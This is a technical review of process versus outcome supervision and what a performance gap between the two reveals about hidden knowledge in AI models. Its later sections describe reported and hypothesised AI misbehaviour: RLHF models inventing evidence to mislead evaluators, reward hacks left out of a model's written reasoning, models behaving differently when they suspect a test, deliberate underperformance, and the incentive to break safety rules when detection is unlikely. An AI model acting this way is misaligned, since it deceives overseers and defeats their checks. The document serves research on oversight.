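The number of possible answers also affects the size of the gap. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that models solving 500 competition mathematics problems almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. When they tested AI judges, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of a smaller judge's. A judge has only two options, so a guess is right half the time. If it evaluates 60% of cases properly and guesses the rest, it gets 80% right, and a quarter of those correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

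This makes judging a good place to find bad reasoning that doesn't lower the score. Hidden knowledge would more likely show up where steps that overseers reject raise the score. Uesato and colleagues expected such cases outside mathematics, but their example is not encouraging. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might earn higher ratings by manipulating its users, and overseers who refused to approve the manipulation would produce a positive gap.

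## What can produce a gap when the overseers are missing nothing?

Even when overseers understand every useful step in a task and object to none of them, there can still be a gap between the two models. The cause is then a confound, meaning some other difference between the training runs. A confound that hurts the process-trained model's performance raises the gap, which can look like hidden knowledge, while one that hurts the outcome-trained model's performance lowers the gap and can hide such knowledge. Developers can remove most confounds, but each one needs its own control.

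### Is it harder to learn from results?

A final result is one number for a whole attempt, so a model may need more attempts to learn from results than from step rewards. Trained on the same number of attempts, the outcome-trained model would then do worse, and the gap would be too low.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this disadvantage is smaller than researchers had assumed. They consider a fixed collection of *n* recorded attempts, each with *H* steps. Under process supervision, the learner sees the reward for every step. Under outcome supervision, it sees only the total. The learner can still estimate the step rewards by looking for the reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals. With high probability, the resulting error in the predicted score of any strategy is at most a constant times

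*H*^1.5 × √(*C* × *L* / *n*)

Here *L* grows slowly with the number of reward functions the learner considers, and *C* measures how well the recorded attempts cover the strategy. The learner can then use the estimated step rewards in any method designed for process supervision. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon *H*. But if attempts become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many to keep the same guarantee.

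The theorem depends on *C* being reasonably small. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the new strategy takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the recorded attempts chose at random, and the new strategy always takes the first option. Each of its actions appears in half the recorded attempts, so *C* is 2, although its full sequence appears in only one attempt in 1,024. Jia and colleagues show that outcome supervision only needs data covering the separate actions, not whole sequences as was usually thought. If the estimate is too high for one step and too low for another, the errors can cancel in a single attempt, but not in every attempt when many attempts pass through the same situation by different routes.

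Language models fit this assumption badly. If the situation is all the text written so far, two attempts share a situation only if they began with exactly the same words. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the separate actions then amounts to covering whole sequences, which brings back the 1,024. Their theorem also applies only to data collected in advance. For models that collect their own data as they learn, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar near-equivalence under a related coverage condition. But they also construct a family of two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed to learn grows with *d*² when each step is rewarded and exponentially in *d* when only the result is, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the reward function.

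Jia and colleagues infer that any observed gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from an inherent difficulty in learning from outcomes. This is reasonable for the comparison they study, but they define the step rewards as the true ones, which always add up to the final result, so their overseers never undervalue a good step. Their theorem therefore can't show that a gap between training on outcomes and training on overseers' approval comes from the algorithms.

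The formula suggests training both models on more data as a control. The error bound halves when the number of attempts quadruples, so a gap caused by training difficulty should shrink towards zero, while a gap caused by steps that overseers refuse to approve should remain.

### Step rewards that teach the wrong thing

The formula behind a process reward can also mislead a model. Many automatic methods score a step by the chance of success from that point, and Jia and colleagues prove that adding up such scores can favour the wrong strategy. It is safer to score a step by its advantage, which is the expected result after the step minus the expected result before it, if the same fixed model finishes the task in both cases. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage under any fixed model, even a poor one, leads to the best strategy if training estimates the advantage accurately and maximizes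 its sum over the whole attempt.

For example, a model might be able to solve a problem by algebra, which earns 1 point when done properly, or by trial and error, which earns 0.6 on average. The scores are produced by having an older model finish the solutions. The older model always gets the algebra wrong, and would use trial and error if left to choose.

| Step reward | Method | First step | Second step | Total |
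|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Algebra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of success | Trial and error | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Advantage | Algebra | −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Advantage | Trial and error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the chance of success teaches trial and error, because it counts the same 0.6 twice. An outcome-trained model would learn algebra and score 0.4 points more, and the scoring formula would cause the whole gap. Training on the advantage instead gives the right ranking and the right margin, but only if the rewards are added up across steps. A model trained one step at a time would get −0.6 for starting the algebra and would avoid it under either formula.

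Some process rewards teach a model nothing. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes many attempts to reward steps in tasks such as linear algebra and logical inference. The researchers divided the reasoning by sentence, by line and by explicit tags, and scored the pieces with an AI judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain this, since a program can check the intermediate values in such tasks. A developer who compared one of these process-trained models with a working outcome-trained one would have found a positive gap. To guard against this, developers can first try the process reward on an easy version of the task where they know the right steps, and check that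 a model learns them.

### Too few labels, and careless ones

Step labels cost much more than final answers, and Uesato and colleagues had human step labels for only 530 of their 7,118 training problems. If developers spend the same amount on both kinds of supervision, the process-trained model trains on far fewer problems and the gap rises. The gap falls if they use the same number of problems for both, because the process-trained model then gets much more information about each one.

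Developers can check whether the gap comes from having too few step labels by training on a quarter, half and all of them. If the gap falls from 12 points to 8 and then 5, it will probably fall further with more labels. If it stays at 12, the number of labels is not the problem.

Labels can also be wrong because overseers were careless. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations, either because the annotator often disagreed with others or because annotators had flagged the problem as ambiguous. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, so few of the disagreements can have come from not knowing the math. Rejecting a sound step has the same effect on training, and raises the gap, whether the overseer was tired or didn't understand the step.

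Repeated labelling can distinguish careless mistakes from shared blind spots. If overseers make independent mistakes on 20% of steps, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 10% and a majority vote of five on about 6%. Overseers with the same training tend to share blind spots, so asking more of them won't correct those. If the gap narrows when several overseers label each step, it was therefore partly due to carelessness.

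Automatic labels have a different kind of noise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* warns that they depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. A model that corrects an earlier mistake will make the mistaken step look sound. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team removed some of this noise by having an AI judge check 860,000 automatically labeled solutions. They kept only the solutions where the judge and the automatic labels put the first error in the same place, which was about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on these solutions was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the automatic labels.

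### A reward model that stops representing its overseers

Overseers may understand a task perfectly, and the reward model that scores steps in their place may still give high scores to nonsense.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition problems, using only the scores from a process reward model. They tried two reward models. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 out of 1, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's, the reward reached 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. Qwen's reward model was built to find errors, and the language model had learned to write a single error-free sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

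To see what the first language model had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised its average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 increase, or 43%. Few of the answers were right, so the rest of the increase didn't come from sound mathematics either. In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing had barely changed the reward, so checking the reward model before training would not have revealed this weakness.

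Tiwari and colleagues did not train an outcome-supervised version, and these problems were so hard for such a small model that outcome training might not have raised accuracy much either. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, which began to give empty or extremely short answers after about 30 rounds of training with a process reward model. Using a reward model trained differently on the same data delayed the problem considerably. A developer could therefore get quite different gaps by stopping at round 25 or round 35, or by changing how the reward model was trained.

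Over-optimization of this kind increases the gap on any test of real performance. Developers can limit it by using a held-out test to decide when to stop optimizing, and can detect it by asking the overseers to score a sample of steps themselves. If the overseers reject steps that the reward model approves, the reward model is at fault.

### How large is a step?

Splitting a solution into small steps can widen the gap, even when overseers would understand the whole solution. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), most developers split text at line breaks or other fixed markers, which often cut across the structure of the reasoning, especially in computer code. An experienced programmer who would understand a whole function immediately may reject a sensible line when shown one line at a time, because its purpose appears only ten lines later.

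Large steps tend to lower the gap. In the MONA coding task, a model could also cheat within one step, by writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. If the overseers don't notice this, neither training method discourages it, so both models can learn to cheat this way and the gap won't reveal it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately.

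Sometimes the model changes the size of its steps. *ExpRL* (2026) describes a language model that normally divided its reasoning with headings, which the researchers used to separate the steps for scoring. After process training with a length penalty, many of its answers had only one step or none. When an answer has only one step, rewarding each step means rewarding the whole answer, so process training becomes much like outcome training. The researchers attribute the change to an interaction with the length penalty, because the number of steps stayed more varied without it. But that run also used a different version of the model, so the comparison isn't exact.

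Developers can avoid this by using boundaries that the model can't move, such as the end of each tool call or conversation turn. They can also run the comparison twice, with a different step size each time. The overseers know the same things both times, so any change in the gap must come from the step size.

### Different starts, unequal tuning and biased tests

Two models that start from different points may still differ at the end of training. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the starting model even changed the sign of the gap. Measured against the same imitation model, the gap was −1.2 points when final-answer training started from a model that had been given only five worked examples, and +2.1 points when it started from the imitation model itself. Starting both runs from the same saved model removes this confound.

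The effects of better engineering can be harder to notice. Uesato and colleagues saved each outcome-trained model at five points in training and kept the one with the lowest error on the test questions. They chose when to stop training the imitation model without looking at its test results. With 1,319 test questions and about 77% accuracy, chance moves a score by about 1.2 points. If the five saved models had been equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would have added about 1.3 points. The real benefit was probably smaller because the saved models would have failed many of the same questions, but even a smaller benefit matters when the gap is −1.2 points.

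The researchers' most closely matched pair of models also learned from different searches. For the outcome-based version, they generated 96 complete solutions and trained on the one with the highest score. For the process-based version, they generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the best one. Both methods generated a similar amount of text, but the second can combine good steps that never appeared together in one solution. For a fair comparison, developers should give both models the same search method, computing power and number of tuning attempts, and choose the final versions using questions that aren't in the test.

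The test itself may favour one model. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen used two tests to compare reward models trained on three kinds of step labels. In the first, each reward model picked one of eight solutions, and its score was the share of its picks with correct final answers. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there was one. Its score was F1, which combines accuracy on sound and faulty solutions.

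| Source of step labels | Number of solutions | Picking a correct answer | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from results | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses completely between the two tests. The labels computed from results did best on the test that counts results, while the human judgments of steps did best at judging steps, with less than a third of the data. The differences in the first test are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. But a developer who used only that test would have concluded that human judgment added nothing. A fair comparison needs both tests, and preferably a third that resembles neither model's training reward.

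### Approval that depends on results

In all these cases, developers may see a gap that doesn't come from anything the overseers missed. Contamination, in which information about results leaks into the process feedback, instead shrinks the gap, even when the overseers are missing a great deal, because it lets the process-trained model learn what the outcome-trained one learns.

Zhang and colleagues point out that labels computed from results, by design, teach a reward model to predict eventual success, when its purpose is to check whether the current step is correct. They also found that several existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that these models had partly come to score results rather than steps.

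Farquhar and colleagues tested a subtler form of contamination in their loan task. Normally, an AI rater provided MONA's approval for the applicant summary. In this test, a copy of the model that was no longer being trained used the summary to make the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model being trained still had no incentive to cooperate with its own later steps, so one might expect MONA to keep working.

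Reward hacking returned anyway. The model learned to write more favourably about applicants of one nationality, which swayed the frozen copy's decisions. Swapping the applicants' nationalities confirmed that nationality affected the decisions. The model could no longer gain by coordinating with its future self, but coordinating with the copy worked just as well.

Suppose the outcome-trained model scores 0.9 and a MONA model with uncontaminated approval scores 0.4, a gap of 0.5. If contaminated approval raises the MONA model's score to 0.8, the gap falls to 0.1. The smaller gap might reassure developers, even though both models now discriminate by nationality.

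Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Rank | How the overseer decides whether to approve a step | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
| 2 | Predict how useful it will be if the model continues, without watching it continue | Allows only steps whose value the overseer can see |
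| 3 | Ask a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | The predictor may foresee that a trick will pay without revealing it |
| 4 | Finish the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and use the reward | The model can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| 5 | Have the model finish in a simulator and judge the consequences | Rewards tricks that work in the simulator |
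| 6 | Have the model finish in reality and repeat the calculations of ordinary RL | The same as ordinary RL |

The researchers support the ranking mainly with argument and leave a realistic test of the whole range to future work. The experiment with the frozen copy illustrates the problem with the fourth method.

The third method, a prediction market, makes the gap especially hard to interpret. A research team can give overseers more knowledge, so if consulting one narrows the gap, the team may have understood steps that the overseers had missed. But traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden references to nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and keep the reason to themselves. The gap would then narrow just as much, even though the overseers had learned nothing.

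To prevent contamination, developers should record approval of a step before anyone carries it out, and keep results and reference answers away from whoever approves it. They should also ask predictors to explain their forecasts, so that overseers can reject a step that works for an unacceptable reason.

### Varying the feedback and the horizon separately

Even with the other confounds removed, the usual comparison changes both the kind of feedback and the horizon over which the model gets credit. The outcome-trained model learns from results and gets credit over the whole episode, while a MONA model learns from approval and gets credit for one step. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the horizon in their main experiments, and only the source of approval in the test with the frozen copy. Developers can separate the two effects by training four models, one for each combination of feedback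 and horizon.

All four should start from the same saved model and receive one score per step. For two of them, overseers estimate in advance how much better the step is than what the model would usually do next. For the other two, a copy of the original model finishes the task several times from before the step and several times from after it, and the score is the difference in average results. Both kinds of score estimate the step's advantage, so adding up either one over an episode does not count the same benefit twice. Training uses only the current step's score when the horizon is one step, and the sum when it is the whole episode.

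Here are invented results for two companies that train models to lay out chips:

| Source of step scores | First company, one step | First company, whole episode | Second company, one step | Second company, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' approval | 62 | 68 | 62 | 80 |
| Results | 74 | 84 | 64 | 84 |

Both companies would report the same gap from the usual comparison, 84 − 62 = 22 points. At the first company, replacing approval with results adds 12 points with the short horizon and 16 with the long one, for an average of 14. Lengthening the horizon adds 6 or 10 points, for an average of 8. At the second company, replacing approval with results adds only 3 points on average, while lengthening the horizon adds 19. Training on approval with the long horizon produces a model that scores 80 there, so the second company has little reason to think its overseers are missing much.

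The first company's 14 points are the part of the gap due to its overseers' judgment. The overseers may have failed to recognize good placements, but they may also have rightly rejected placements that the simulator overrates. The company would need a better simulator to tell which. The 68 needs checking too, because giving a model credit for later approval can also reward it for influencing the overseers who give that approval.

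Four models also take more computing power than two, and each may need more than one run. If repeated runs leave a standard error of 2 points in each of the four averages, the estimated effect of the overseers' judgment also has a standard error of 2 points. The first company's 14 points would then be far too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the second company's 3 points.

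## Can a model hide knowledge or deceive without producing a gap?

A model can hide knowledge or deceive without producing a gap. The gap is the difference between the two models' test scores, so it leaves out anything the test doesn't reward and anything the models have in common. A process-trained model can also close the gap by misleading its overseers.

### Knowledge that neither score reflects

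For a fair comparison, developers start both training runs from the same model, so both copies begin with the same knowledge. If the original model learned some dangerous chemistry from its training data, both copies probably retain it after they are trained to lay out chips. That knowledge doesn't affect the gap, because the chip simulator gives no points for chemistry. The gap can also miss knowledge that does earn points. If both copies use a trick that nobody understands, and it adds 6 points to each score, the gap stays the same.

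Some knowledge never reaches a model's outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models encode facts that they don't state. They collected many possible answers to each question and ranked them in several ways. They measured knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher.

Their "external" rankings used only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, such as the probability of writing an answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their "internal" ranking came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the network's activity. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal ranking is more accurate than every external one.

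The researchers used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model marked them. If the reference answer wasn't among the 1,000, the researchers added it.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers had two correct answers to rank, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The results for Google's Gemma model were:

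| Ranking method | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | Volvo Buses, tied with BMW Group | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Gemma did not write "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

The probe did better than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question, by an average of 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking of one right answer and four wrong ones puts the right one first a fifth of the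 time, but luck is unlikely to explain why the probe did better in all twelve comparisons.

Reinforcement learning would probably not bring out such knowledge, because it can only reinforce answers the model produces. If the right answer doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, outcome training can rarely reward it and overseers can rarely approve it. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar limit when they used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 answers. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

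These results don't show that the models were concealing anything. The researchers compare the effect to having a word on the tip of your tongue, and the facts were trivia that an overseer could look up. The models were also small. But the external rankings used exact probabilities, which a person reading a single answer doesn't see, so the measure may understate how much an ordinary overseer misses.

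### Fooling the overseers within one step

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step, because a model still gains by making its current step look as good as possible. In their coding task, only the penalty for long programs kept a program that merely recognized each test from scoring well.

They argue that single-step hacks are less dangerous than longer ones. Developers decide how large a step is, which limits the harm one step can do, and a single action offers fewer ways to interfere with an evaluation than a long plan. They expect most single-step hacks to produce useless work rather than a disaster. That may be right, but useless work that looks good can still get a high score.

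*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that training can teach a model to fool people in one step. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the feedback usually reaches the language model through a reward model. The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

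For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on the preferences of people who compare chatbots online, and the other was trained specifically for the task on judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated their human evaluators, who usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

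They then asked 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program, to judge work the models had produced before and after this training. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
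| Change in human approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. With the task-specific reward, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. In programming, the corresponding rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The reading models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model learned to write less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones.

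Nobody had told these models to mislead people, but what they did is still deception by a behavioural definition. Developers commonly use rewards like those in the reading task. Each answer was a single step, so shortening the optimization horizon would have changed nothing.

The evaluators worked quickly on passages of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), and more time would presumably have helped them. The models were also small, and few developers would use them today. But overseers will be short of time or expertise on any task that strains their abilities, and developers hope the gap will be useful on those tasks.

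How deception affects the gap depends on how performance is measured. Suppose an outcome-trained model gets 60% of answers right and people approve 62% of them, while a process-trained model gets 50% right and people approve 52%. The gap is 10 points on either measure. The process-trained model then becomes more persuasive but no more accurate, and approval of its answers rises to 61%. If routine evaluation relies on human approval, the gap falls to 1 point. If it relies on correct answers, the gap is still 10 points, and developers may look for hidden knowledge in the outcome-trained model when the process-trained one is misleading them.

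More recent work suggests that further training could make this worse. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays if

extra reward > probability of detection × penalty

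If breaking the rule earns 2 extra points and the penalty for being caught is 10, breaking it raises the agent's average score whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. At a detection rate of 30%, the agent loses an average of 1 point per violation. If training makes it better at evading the monitor and the rate drops to 10%, it gains an average of 1 point. A process-trained agent that learned to evade the monitor this way would score higher and narrow the gap while becoming less trustworthy. Baum argues from incentives and does not measure how often real models do this, but the rising approval in the experiments by Wen and colleagues is consistent with the argument.

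### Reasoning that looks clean

Overseers who judge a model's written reasoning can also train it to stop mentioning what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how its developers did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). They meant to penalize shortcuts that exploit the scoring, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

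During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, we can estimate what happened to every 100 hacks the model would have made at the start:

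| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking rose by about a quarter and silent hacks roughly quadrupled, but an overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the wording hardly changed, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

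The model may not have intended to hide anything. Training penalized certain words, so the model used them less. Google was not comparing outcome training with process training, so the accident does not show how large a gap would have been. But a developer who rewards each reasoning step for looking honest applies similar pressure. If a process-trained model keeps exploiting a faulty score without mentioning it, it earns the same points as an outcome-trained model that exploits it openly, and the gap would be close to zero. A low rate of trace errors would add to the false reassurance.

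Models also depend less on written reasoning than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from this testing that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

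One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model's written steps need not represent its reasoning. This limitation of process supervision is much more serious when a model can solve such hard problems without writing any steps.

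### Models that suspect a test

Developers calculate the gap from tests, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found such an influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the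 model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Test awareness might have made the model more careful, or it might have made no difference that a developer would care about. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

If a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, the gap measures only behaviour under testing. Both models might follow the rules and score 80 in the test, giving a gap of zero, while only one follows them in ordinary use. Baum argues that training could produce this pattern. A model that can distinguish safety training from task training can learn to respect safety rules in the first and treat them as obstacles in the second. A model might also underperform on purpose in one of the two training runs, in which case the gap would no longer measure the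 difference in ability.

### Whether supervising steps settles what a model wants

Two models can also take the same steps for different reasons. Byrnes and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, have objected that supervising a model's steps doesn't determine what it is aiming at.

Ngo made his case before MONA existed, against myopic training in general. Suppose an overseer gives approval *M*(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in situation *s*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. Ngo pointed out that for any such approvals, there is a reward that would teach the same behaviour under ordinary RL:

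*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the highest approval available in *s*′)

For example, an overseer might give 8 points for writing thorough tests or 5 for easy ones, then up to 6 for the program, which is the last step. With γ = 1, the equivalent rewards for the tests in ordinary RL are 8 − 6 = 2 and 5 − 6 = −1. Ordinary RL then adds the 6 points for the best program, so the totals are again 8 and 5. Both kinds of training therefore favour thorough tests by 3 points.

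Ngo concluded that a short horizon does not by itself prevent long-term planning. If overseers approve of steps that will help later, a model can earn more approval by working out which steps those are. Ngo also doubted that myopic training would prevent manipulation. His example was a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. A prediction detailed enough to train a capable novelist would contain the propaganda, which might sway the overseer.

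Rohin Shah, who later co-authored MONA, agreed that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks myopically, but argued that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. For example, developers rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets, and it learned to circle and hit the same ones repeatedly. An overseer judging each move would not have approved the circling. Ngo replied that overseers who approve steps because of their expected results bring back the incentives they were trying to avoid.

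Shah and Ngo eventually traced much of their disagreement to whether overseers can judge a step other than by predicting its results. Shah thought overseers could if they were more capable than the model in training, for instance because other AI systems helped them. Ngo wanted to think more about what that help would involve. His objection is strongest when the overseers know less than the model, which is also when a gap would be most interesting.

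Byrnes objects that a model trained with process supervision could acquire preferences by accident. He accepts that process supervision avoids one serious problem, rewarding a model for gaining power in the real world. But overseers care about the future, so a capable model needs expectations about the future to predict what they will approve. Byrnes thinks the model would probably come to prefer some futures over others. Training strengthens those preferences as long as they lead to steps that overseers like. They might lead to steps that overseers dislike only in a situation unlike anything in training, such as a real opportunity to escape human control, and by then it could be too late to correct the model.

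In reply to such concerns, Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA offers no guarantee. A model might reason about its own goals and take a step that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward this, but the kind of model that does well in training might be inclined to do it anyway. They don't think this is inevitable, and they expect reinforcement learning to give developers finer control over how a model relates to its future self than anyone has over how people relate to theirs.

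Shah and colleagues claim that MONA removes an incentive, while Byrnes and Ngo say that removing it does not settle what the model's aims are. Both claims can be true. The second matters more for the gap, because a model with troubling long-term preferences and a model without them could take the same steps throughout training and every test. They would then get the same scores, so the gap could not distinguish them.

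### What a small gap rules out

If the two runs are well matched and the score is sound, a small gap suggests that outcome training did not find a large advantage on this test in steps that overseers would have refused to approve. A chip company with a gap of 1 point does not need to search for a secret design principle behind its outcome-trained model's lead, because there is hardly any lead. The test's precision limits this conclusion. If two models each get about 77% of 1,319 questions right and their errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to about 3 points in either direction.

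A small gap is weak evidence that a model is honest, because many deceptive models would produce one too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers think there is a 10% chance that their process-trained model is misleading its overseers. They expect a small gap 80% of the time if the model is honest and 60% of the time if it isn't. Finding a small gap should then lower their estimate of the chance of deception only from 10% to 7.7%. If deception works by raising approval, which is what the test measures, a small gap could be more likely with a deceptive model than with an honest one. In that case, finding one should make the developers slightly more suspicious.

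## How could a developer tell what a gap is made of, and when to worry?

A developer who finds a gap can look for its cause with four tests, in this order:

1. Rescore both models on tests kept out of training.
2. Change the inputs that the outcome-trained model might be exploiting, and see whether its lead disappears.
3. Explain the outcome-trained model's method to the overseers, and see whether they judge new steps differently.
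4. Train the process-supervised model again with the better-informed overseers, and see whether the gap closes.

This order of tests is a synthesis, not an established procedure. Researchers have tried versions of the first three separately, but nobody appears to have published a study that runs all four on one pair of models. The tests that take the least work come first. They also make the later ones safer, because they can catch a trick that merely exploits the scoring before the developer teaches it to overseers. Overseers who learned such a trick might start approving it, and the gap would then close because they were rewarding the trick. The tests assume that the developer has already matched the two training runs, for instance with the four-model comparison that separates the effects of feedback and horizon.

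### Rescoring both models

A model's score usually falls when it moves from the routine test to a held-out one. If we call that fall the model's drop, then

gap on the measured score = gap on held-out tests + (outcome-trained model's drop − process-trained model's drop)

In the earlier example of a 20-point gap, the chip company's outcome-trained model scored 85 on the fast simulator after equal tuning and 76 on the slower one. The process-trained model scored 71 on both. The gap therefore shrank from 14 points to 5, and the outcome-trained model's 9-point drop accounts for the difference. If the process-trained model had also dropped by 9 points, the gap would have stayed at 14.

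Even an honest program tends to score slightly lower on held-out data than on a public test. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs that make predictions from tables of data. The agents could check their programs against a public test, in which the researchers had planted a shortcut that did not work on the held-out data. In one task, every label was a coin flip, so an honest program would be right only about half the time. The median drop on this task was 25 percentage points in runs that AI judges classified as reward hacking, and 0.5 points in the others. But 69% of the other runs also did at least slightly worse on the held-out data, so the size of a drop is much more informative than whether there is one. The judges saw the held-out scores before classifying the runs, so these figures can't independently confirm the classifications.

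A drop can also come from lack of ability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might need both in one query. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller drops on the held-out tests, but every model had some drop.

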